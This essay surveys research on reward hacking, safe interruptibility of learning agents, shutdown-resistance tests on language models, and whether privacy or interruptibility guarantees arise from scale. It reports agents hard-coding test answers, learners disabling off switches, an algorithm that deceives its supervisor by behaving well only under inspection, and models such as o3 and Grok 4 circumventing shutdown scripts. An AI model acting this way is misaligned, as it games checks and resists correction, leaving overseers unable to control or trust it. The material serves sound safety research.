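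Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. They measured how far the models shifted towards a coding style when they believed the grader preferred it. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points before training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Learning to cheat therefore seems to make models respond more strongly to what they believe graders prefer, but by very different amounts.

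A model can pick up such habits without being rewarded for them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two models on examples of known exploits and testing them on 13 new types of exploit. When asked to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. A diagram of the rewards in a later training stage would not include what the models had learned from these examples.

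Agents in 2026 often exploit the tests that measure their work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that they hard-code answers to automated tests or attack the tests themselves, sometimes despite instructions not to. It cites Thaman's finding that 72% of such episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, so a monitor looking for one would miss the other 28%. Some awareness of grading may never appear in text. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

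## Safe interruptibility and the choice of learning rule

Even an agent with a correct reward function, and no way to tamper with it, can learn the wrong behaviour from being shut down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside.

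The designers still prefer carrying to sorting, and the reward function reflects that. The robot goes wrong because it treats the shutdowns as part of the job when it learns.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins with how the interruption works. The operator leaves the robot's observations alone and temporarily replaces its policy. An interruption scheme consists of a function I(s), which marks the states where an interruption should start, a policy π_INT to follow in the meantime, such as "stop moving", and a probability θ. If the agent's own policy is π, it takes action a in state s with probability

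θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s).

Here θ is not the chance that someone presses the button. It is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed it.

A learner is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, θ can be raised towards 1 in a way that still lets the agent's own policy become optimal for a world without interruptions. Given the interrupted agent's actual history up to time t, let V*ₜ be the expected future reward if the best uninterrupted policy took over, and Vₜ the expected future reward if the agent's own policy π continued without interruptions. The definition requires V*ₜ − Vₜ to shrink to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires only the gap's average over time to do so.

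### Avoiding the button without touching it

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to show how an agent can fail to meet this definition. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent stays where it is, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

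- Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- If interruptions take effect at least half the time in state 2, taking a is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The final 0.5 assumes full reward at every later step.
- Always taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore take b forever. It never enters the state where operators can interrupt it, and its policy stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum of 2, however long it learns.

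### The term that lets interruptions in

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning rules that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the long-run value of each action in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, both rules make the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. They differ only in the target.

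| Rule | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is a fresh draw from the agent's own policy |

Suppose the table already holds the correct values for the two-state world without interruptions. In state 2, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. In state 1, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.9. The agent takes a in state 1 and arrives in state 2, where an operator interrupts it and forces it to take b. The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because Sarsa uses the value of the forced action. If half the visits to state 2 end this way, Sarsa's target for a averages 1.75, which is below 1.9, so the agent comes to prefer b in state 1.

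Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe Sarsa. The agent still carries out the forced action, but the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. That action is *a* except when the agent is exploring, so the target goes back to 2.

### What the theorem assumes

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof for Q-learning relies on an older result that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, whoever chooses the actions. Interruptions change how often the agent tries each action, but not what it learns from each try.

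The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a robot that can break itself beyond repair. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and exploration fades slowly enough that it never stops entirely.

An agent that obeyed every interruption might never learn what its own choices would have led to, so θ may reach 1 only in the limit. The proof allows, for example, θ = 1 − 1/ln t at time step t. Under this schedule the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion, which few people would accept from a machine's emergency stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules guard against an operator who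 tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

They also extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this agent meets the weaker, averaged definition of safe interruptibility. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. However, nobody can build the agent, and it would have to keep taking long runs of random actions forever.

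The difficulty arises when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. None of this is needed if developers train the agent without interruptions, fix its policy and then add the override.

### On-policy learning is not the dividing line

Sarsa learns on-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including any interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the best policy whatever the agent is doing. This difference does not by itself mean that off-policy learners are safe to interrupt and on-policy learners are not.

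An early experiment seemed to fit. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a small grid in which an agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point per step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, but the agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not.

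Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on which move it learned from. The interruption replaced the agent's proposed move, "left", with "up", which pushed it against a wall. Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the executed move instead of the proposed one. Otherwise it would have learned that going left sometimes gets an agent stuck, treating the interruption as a property of the corridor.

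*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the on-policy explanation is wrong. Its "Virtual Sarsa" algorithm, which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy because it estimates the value of the agent's current policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt argue that the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit is what matters.

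Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. If nothing modifies the agent's actions, this equals π(a | s). Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the model covers much more than an off switch. It can also describe a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act, or a robot that damages its own motors.

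Langlois and Everitt then use influence diagrams to identify two incentives to get around such modifications. An agent with an adversarial state incentive gains by moving to situations where the modification constrains it less, for example by disabling an off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive gains by changing its policy to avoid triggering the modification, for example by looking harmless under inspection.

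| Objective | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |

Reward maximisation here means black-box search. The algorithm tries out whole policies and favours those that collect the most reward, so it also favours any behaviour that reduces interruptions and raises the total. It has no separate term for the next action that a designer could correct. Ordinary Sarsa falls in between, because it accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one.

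### An agent that behaves well only under inspection

Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small task where an agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, the agent earns 0 points for doing the job properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 points respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

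Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept catching them. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy chose reality, did the job properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw after the supervisor let it through. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

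The evolution strategy earned the most reward and was the only algorithm to deceive its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite earning less, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

A learner that is indifferent to changes in its actions is also indifferent to harmful ones. In another of the 2017 grids, an agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal for a small bonus, after which most of its moves are random. In Langlois and Everitt's versions of the two grids, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing what to record. If they record the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the drunkenness as part of the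 world and learns to avoid it.

### Several learners at once

Interruptions to one agent can also mislead another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes the wheel to brake, except when Bob's car is so close that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car learns that tailgating keeps both cars moving fast, and Adam becomes afraid to take the wheel even though he still has full control of his car.

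Giving each car a safely interruptible learning rule does not solve this, because Adam's interruptions change the world that Bob's car is learning about. With several learners, there may also be no optimal policy for them to converge to. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require instead that, given the current estimates, the state and the agent's action, the probabilities of the possible updates do not depend on θ. Q-learning meets this condition if every agent can see what all the others do. If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails the condition even in a game where two players try to pick the same option. It can meet the condition again if the agents receive a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they can leave those steps out of their learning.

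### Why trainers cannot simply delete interrupted episodes

Deleting whole interrupted episodes, rather than just the interrupted steps, can introduce its own bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small example. Action a is worth γ/3 and action b is worth γ/2, so b is better. Action a leads at random to either a good state or a bad one. If operators interrupt the agent every time it reaches the bad state, and trainers delete those episodes, only a's good outcomes remain in the data. Action a then appears to be worth 2γ/3, so the agent switches to it. As a result, the agent reaches the bad state more often, and operators have to interrupt it more often.

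El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias by deleting only the steps at which the override was in force, so the step that led into the bad state stays in the data. Their proof requires that whether a step is interrupted does not depend on where that step's action leads.

Developers could make the same mistake with a coding agent. Suppose the agent can fix a fault by editing a file carefully or by running a risky script, and an engineer stops the script whenever it starts deleting records. If the developers drop every stopped run from the training data, the remaining runs will make it look as if the script never deletes records.

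### What carries over to language models

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely. These methods don't use a table of values, so they have no next-action term to replace. If the warehouse robot learned this way and its interrupted trips counted as zero, trips outside would average 0.5 and sorting would average 0.6, so training would make it more likely to stay indoors.

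Leike and colleagues classify policy gradients, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though they say a simple modification can sometimes help. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods in general could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The agent had three options, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a modification made it choose an option less often the more its policy favoured that option.

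| Algorithm | Policy it learned | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa | Always the best option | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | Mostly the worst option | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | About half each on the best and middle options | −0.54 |

The evolution strategy exploited the modification and Q-learning ignored it, but REINFORCE did neither. Langlois and Everitt left a precise description of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. The proofs for Q-learning therefore give no assurance about language models.

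A developer who gives stopped tasks no reward risks discouraging whatever led people to stop them, which could include useful behaviour such as telling the user about a problem. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue interrupted episodes in simulation. For example, a stopped coding agent could finish its task in an isolated copy of the system and receive its reward for that.

The theorems also assume that an interruption replaces the agent's action, whereas a language-model agent often receives its shutdown as a message and then has to decide whether to comply. It may resist the first shutdown it ever receives because it infers from its instructions that stopping would leave the task unfinished, and indifference to past interruptions would not prevent that.

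In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent might prefer one ten-hour run to another, but would have no preference between a ten-hour run and a two-hour one. Thornley proves that, together with other conditions, this makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any particular length of time. He argues that such agents would be both useful and easy to shut down.

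### Shutdown tests on language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from asking models to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned each model partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%.

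Thorstad doubts that these results show that dangerous AI would be hard to switch off. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the experiment covered a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. He also cites work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which still clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three models. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and objects only to inferring catastrophe from that. He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make models perform much worse, so the size of the problem matters when deciding whether to adopt them.

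The tests by Biyani and colleagues partly address his complaint about relying on a single task. Across seven models, agents failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. These agents could check whether a request was genuine. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after an agent had checked and received confirmation.

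Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table shows results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored genuine request, could check | Ignored genuine request, could not check | Stopped for fake request, could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
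| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to check whether a request was genuine, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. A model may therefore have a low failure rate on genuine requests because it will obey anyone. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to be interruptible only in the ways their designers specify.

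Models that carried on mostly gave reasons about the request or the task. In about a quarter of the failures in the developer sessions, the model wrote that the task took priority, and in about a fifth it wrote that the request might not be genuine. Some models took a warning about their token budget as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons may not be the real causes, however. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals that a model might have acquired in training.

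### Conduct and indifference

The warehouse robot that has learned to stay indoors would pass a shutdown test, because it stops whenever someone successfully interrupts it. The problem is how it behaves when nobody is interrupting it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their tests, since an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

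A high score also reveals little about the learning rule. A model may comply because its developers rewarded compliance, and further training with interruptions could still teach it to avoid situations in which people stop it. A refusal does not identify the rule either, since a model may keep working only because its prompt put the task first.

To test the learning rule, a developer would have to train one agent with interruptions and another without, then compare how they behave when neither is interrupted. This comparison covers only the interruption patterns the developer tried, while the definition covers all of them. It can also mislead when training is short or departs from the theorem's conditions. In Langlois and Everitt's off-switch experiment, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, although it is provably indifferent in the limit. They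 attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which the proof does not allow. The evolution strategy that deceived its supervisor needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms before it found that policy, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

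## Whether these properties have to be designed in

Q-learning ignores interruptions because of the form of its update rule, and more training data would not give ordinary Sarsa the same property. This seems to conflict with a common view in AI research that built-in ideas matter less in the long run than scale. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of that view.

### The bitter lesson

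Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back, and that the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning as computation gets cheaper.

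Sutton would still build something in, but "only the meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity on their own. He also writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they compete for researchers' time.

All his examples have a score, such as games won or words recognised. A program with more computation can try more possibilities and keep whatever raises the score.

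### An argument with three premises

The case that scale will not supply properties such as differential privacy or safe interruptibility goes as follows:

1. Learning improves what its training signal registers.
2. Developers compute that signal from outputs that occurred.
3. These properties are not functions of those outputs.

More data and computation will therefore neither produce the properties nor certify them.

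Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose patients, using the model's error on their files as the signal. More files and a larger model will probably reduce the error. But the error gives the hospital no reason to prefer a private training algorithm to a non-private one that reaches the same error. In practice, it is a reason to choose the non-private one, because the clipping and noise used in private training usually increase the error.

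### Guarantees that nobody aimed for

A system can have a property that its training signal never registered. Chris Watkins devised Q-learning in 1989 as a way to learn good policies, and nobody proved that it was safely interruptible until 2016. Langlois and Everitt give a very short proof of a more general result. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

value of an action = immediate reward + γ · (expected value of the best next action).

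This equation does not include the function that describes how a supervisor modifies the agent's actions, so the solution is the same with or without the supervisor.

The guarantee comes from this equation and does not extend to learning in general. Of the methods Langlois and Everitt compare, black-box reward maximisation is the closest to pure search and the one with incentives both to avoid supervision and to deceive the supervisor. A developer who replaced Q-learning with such a search to get more reward would lose the guarantee without seeing any sign of the loss in the reward.

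Developers use best-of-n sampling to get higher-scoring responses from a language model, but it also guarantees that no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, whether or not they intend this. A quantilizer has the same limit by design.

More computation weakens this guarantee. If the original model gives a disastrous response once in a million times, best-of-10 will do so at most once in 100,000, but best-of-10,000 could do so as often as once in 100.

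Some methods of statistical learning are private without any added noise. A Bayesian method gives each possible model a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the model assigns to each record in the data, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The rescaled weights form the posterior distribution. *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) shows that releasing one model drawn at random from this distribution is differentially private with ε = 4B, if the logarithm of the probability that any model assigns to any record always lies between −B and B. Replacing one person's record changes a model's weight before rescaling by a factor of at most e²ᴮ. The total used for rescaling also changes by a factor of at most e²ᴮ, so each model's probability changes by a factor of at most e⁴ᴮ.

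The method needs no added noise to provide privacy because it is already random, but that randomness makes its estimates less accurate. With large samples, and under standard statistical conditions, a single draw from the posterior has twice the variance of the best non-private estimate. Developers who want a smaller ε can flatten the posterior, which raises the variance to 1 + 4B/ε times that of the best estimate. With B = 1, the plain draw gives ε = 4, and lowering ε to 1 raises the variance from twice to five times that of the best estimate. The privacy proof also fails if models can assign a record probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, because then no finite B exists.

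Drawing exactly from the posterior is often impractical, so programs approximate it by taking many noisy gradient steps, a method called Langevin dynamics. In *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, Heller and Fetaya (2021) show that stopping too early can lose the privacy guarantee of an exact draw. In their example, with about 18 million records, an exact draw satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. After 48 passes through the data, the approximation does not satisfy it even with ε = 38 and the same δ.

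Here, running the program for longer would eventually restore the guarantee, so more computation can sometimes produce privacy. But for problems like training a neural network, the known bounds on how long this takes are far too large to be practical. A developer also could not tell from a low training error that the program had run long enough.

### Training noise that looks private

Ordinary training is random too, and several researchers have asked whether its randomness already hides individual records. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained models on four datasets, varying the random seed and leaving out different records. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing a record did. They treated the variation between seeds as Gaussian noise and calculated ε values between 3.95 and 23.10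 for logistic regression, a simple kind of model, and above 40 for neural networks.

These values are not guarantees. Hyland and Tople assume the Gaussian shape, though they found no strong violation of it. The theorem they use to convert noise into ε applies only when ε is below 1, and they say that larger values only describe how a record's effect compares with the seed's. The values also depend on the dataset, while differential privacy has to hold for every dataset.

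Zeroth-order training saves memory when developers fine-tune large language models. The program picks a random direction rather than calculating a gradient, then compares the model's error at two nearby points along that direction and uses the difference to decide how far to move. In 2024, Tang and colleagues attacked models trained this way without added noise. The models seemed about as private as models from ordinary training with enough added noise for ε = 10.

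*On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan, 2025) proves that the random directions do not guarantee privacy. In its counterexample, every record is zero, which makes the error zero everywhere and every update exactly zero. Changing one record lowers the probability of a zero update from 1 to 0. An attacker who sees a single update can then tell the two datasets apart, so differential privacy fails for every finite ε and every δ below 1. In other examples, the privacy loss of the final model can grow faster than the number of training steps, even when the updates are hidden and the starting weights are random.

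Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators*, found that privacy can depend on how the program draws its random directions. One standard method uses arrows of fixed length. With this method, if a model has two weights and the two points are very close together, every possible gradient estimate lies on a circle through the origin, centred on the true gradient. Suppose Ada's file changes the true gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The circle moves with it and keeps its radius of 1. The old and new circles meet at only two points, so an attacker who knows both gradients can almost always tell which circle an estimate came from.

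If the program also varies the arrow's length, so that its tip can land anywhere in a disc, the possible estimates fill two overlapping discs. This makes a privacy guarantee possible, provided the two gradients are close together and neither is zero. Wang and Tang prove the guarantee only for an idealised version of the method, in which the distance between the two points shrinks to zero.

They describe the choice of distribution as "largely immaterial" for optimisation but "decisive" for privacy. A developer who compared the two methods by how well they train would have little reason to choose the one that can protect privacy, however large the experiment.

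### Training on events that did not happen

Developers can also add missing outcomes to the training signal. Suppose a bank wants its loan model to ignore nationality. For each application x, a program makes a copy x′ in which only the nationality is different. The bank then trains the model to minimise

error on x + λ · (score for x − score for x′)²,

where λ sets how much the second term matters. No applicant submitted x′, but the model really does score it, so the signal registers any difference. With more data and computation, the model should get better at ignoring nationality. Virtual Sarsa uses a similar idea when it learns from an action that the agent never took because a supervisor overrode it.

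The premise that training signals come only from outputs that occurred is therefore false. But simulation works well only if developers can produce the alternative easily and correctly. If an applicant of another nationality would also have had different schools or jobs, changing only the word for nationality does not show what their application would have looked like.

Testing for differential privacy by comparison requires a full training run for each alternative dataset. Comparing the hospital's model with versions that each leave out one of its 50,000 patients would take 50,000 more runs, and many more if each comparison had to allow for random variation. The results still wouldn't show whether the property holds for other datasets the hospital might have had.

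The bank's training signal depends on nationality because someone decided to add the second term. Once the term is there, the model can learn from it, but collecting more loan applications would not have added it.

### What repeated runs can measure

The third premise is true of one model's outputs, but comparing many training runs can reveal part of a property such as privacy. A disputed claim about dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a small set of artificial examples, shows how useful such comparisons can be. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* (not the 2015 paper with the same main title) that condensation protects the original records, based on a proof for a simple case and attacks that had little success. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

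*No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) found a mistake in the main comparison by Dong and colleagues, who had reported that attackers had an advantage of 92.8 percentage points over guessing when a model was trained on a random 1% of the data. The advantage was 1.6 points when measured in the same way as for condensation. Condensation's figure of 1.06 points was therefore not a significant improvement.

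Carlini and colleagues then made two image datasets that differed by one picture, so that one category contained a single picture in the first dataset and two in the second. They trained many models on condensed versions of each dataset and could tell every time which dataset a model came from. By repeating the training, they found a leak that the earlier attacks had missed.

A developer could try to use such measurements to search for training algorithms that produce accurate models and do well in privacy audits. The search would favour algorithms that defeat the auditor's particular attack. An algorithm that hid patient files in the last decimal places of the weights would do very well in an audit that looked only at predictions. Zeroth-order training would also have done well in Tang and colleagues' test, although it has no general privacy guarantee.

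Average results can also hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that flags people who were in the training data only 1.22 times as often as people who were not, which looks like an ε of about 0.2. But an attack could have the same average if it never raised a false alarm for one identifiable tenth of the people and did no better than guessing for the rest.

Better audits would be of limited help, because Gilbert and McMillan proved that any privacy guarantee that is easy to verify is also easy to break. A search guided by repeated runs could therefore remove large leaks but not establish a strong guarantee.

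### Who has to do the designing

The claim that these properties must be designed in could mean that someone has to choose the property, that a human has to invent the mechanism, or that someone has to prove that the mechanism works. The evidence supports some of these claims more strongly than others.

The claim about human invention is the weakest. Q-learning and posterior sampling have useful guarantees that their inventors were not looking for, and AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of difficult new theorems. Developers could give an AI system the definition of differential privacy, a proof checker and a measure of accuracy, and ask it to find the most accurate training algorithm for which it can prove that ε is at most 1.

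The proof checker's verdict would give training a signal that tracks privacy, since a valid proof covers every dataset and every possible output. The checker needs only the text of the algorithm and the proof, so it does not have to infer anything from trained models. The argument from three premises does not apply to a search guided by this signal, and more computation might well lead to better private algorithms. No method can decide for every program whether it is differentially private, but the AI system would only need to find one good program that it could prove private. This also fits Sutton's advice, because people would supply a way to recognise success and leave the discovery to search.

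Someone would still have to choose the property, and a powerful search makes mistakes in that choice more dangerous. If the developers allowed δ = 1/N for a hospital with N patients, the system could publish one randomly chosen file and correctly prove that this met the definition. If they defined a record as one hospital visit, the guarantee would be much weaker for a patient with 100 visits. If they forgot to require accuracy, the system could return the same useless model for every dataset.

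An AI system might notice such mistakes before its developers did and suggest a better definition. It would still need instructions, or knowledge of people's interests, to determine which harms matter. It could not learn from more diagnoses whether the hospital should protect visits, patients or families. Developers also have to choose to keep a guarantee that arose by accident. If they do not know or care that Q-learning ignores interruptions, they have no reason to keep using it when another method earns more reward.

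A system can have a property that nobody has proved. Q-learning ignored interruptions for 27 years before anyone proved that it did. The evidence needed to know that a property holds depends on the property. Anyone who reads a program that always prints 42, and knows that its author chose the number without looking at the data, can see that the output reveals nothing about the data. But a claim that covers every possible dataset, and even outputs with a probability of one in ten billion, requires a general argument about the algorithm. An AI system can write that argument, and a proof checker can confirm it.

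The proof, whether written by a person or an AI system, does not show that the computer's random numbers are good enough or that the hospital ran the program on its patients' files.

### Scaling private language models

Once developers have a private training algorithm, they can use scale to make the models it produces more accurate. To find out how best to do this, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, using clipped gradients and 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise. They could then work out the best way to train a model for a given amount of computation, number of people's texts and ε.

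The amount of noise relative to the batch size largely determines how well a private model learns. A larger batch helps at first, because it spreads the noise over more examples. But if the number of people stays the same, a larger batch also uses each person's text more often, so the program has to add more noise to keep the same ε. Eventually the noise grows in proportion to the batch size, so increasing the batch further brings almost no benefit.

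Private training therefore reaches a point where more computation hardly helps. With texts from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues estimate that this happens at around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. To reduce error further, developers need more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. Without any privacy guarantee, error keeps falling as computation grows, even at very large scales.

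The best private models are also much smaller. For 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. A common rule for ordinary training is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, counting repeats. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

Even a very weak privacy guarantee changes the best design for training. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to find out whose data a model used. Yet the best ratio of text to parameters at this level behaved more like the ratio for ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training. Developers who only add noise to a standard recipe can therefore waste most of their computation. Choosing the model size, batch size and number of steps with privacy in mind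 reduced computation by a factor of between five and 100 compared with the baseline recipes, with similar accuracy and privacy.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Their experiments used models that fill in missing words, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbots. *VaultGemma* builds on the same approach but models the learning rate and estimates error differently.

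The bitter lesson applies to the accuracy of differentially private models, which improves with data and computation up to a limit. Their privacy guarantee comes from gradient clipping, added noise and privacy accounting. Scaling up training without adjusting these would weaken the guarantee, because running more steps on the same data with the same noise increases ε, the bound on privacy loss.

### If no test shows the difference

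The objection that nobody has a reason to care about one of these properties if no test can show whether a system has it is partly right. If two training algorithms gave every possible model the same probability on every possible dataset, either both would be differentially private or neither would. Very small differences between algorithms may not matter. Few patients would have much reason to worry if a hospital promised a δ of 10⁻⁹ and the true value was 10⁻⁸.

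Usually, though, failing to find a difference means only that a particular tester could not find one with the time and access available. An attacker may know more about the other records, or may use a method invented years after the model's release. The hospital cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Carlini and colleagues warn that privacy failures are hard to detect but can be catastrophic when someone attacks the system.

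Other differences appear only when circumstances change or a system has been in use for long enough. The two machines that print 42 give different answers once a 90-year-old replaces the 40-year-old. An agent that does $10 million of damage in one action out of a million will probably pass a test of 10,000 actions, but if it takes a million actions a day, it will do that much damage once a day on average.

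People also have to make some decisions before there is anything to test. When the hospital asks Ada for permission to use her file, it has not yet trained the model, so she can't judge the risk from the model's answers. She can still ask what the training algorithm guarantees to anyone whose file it uses.
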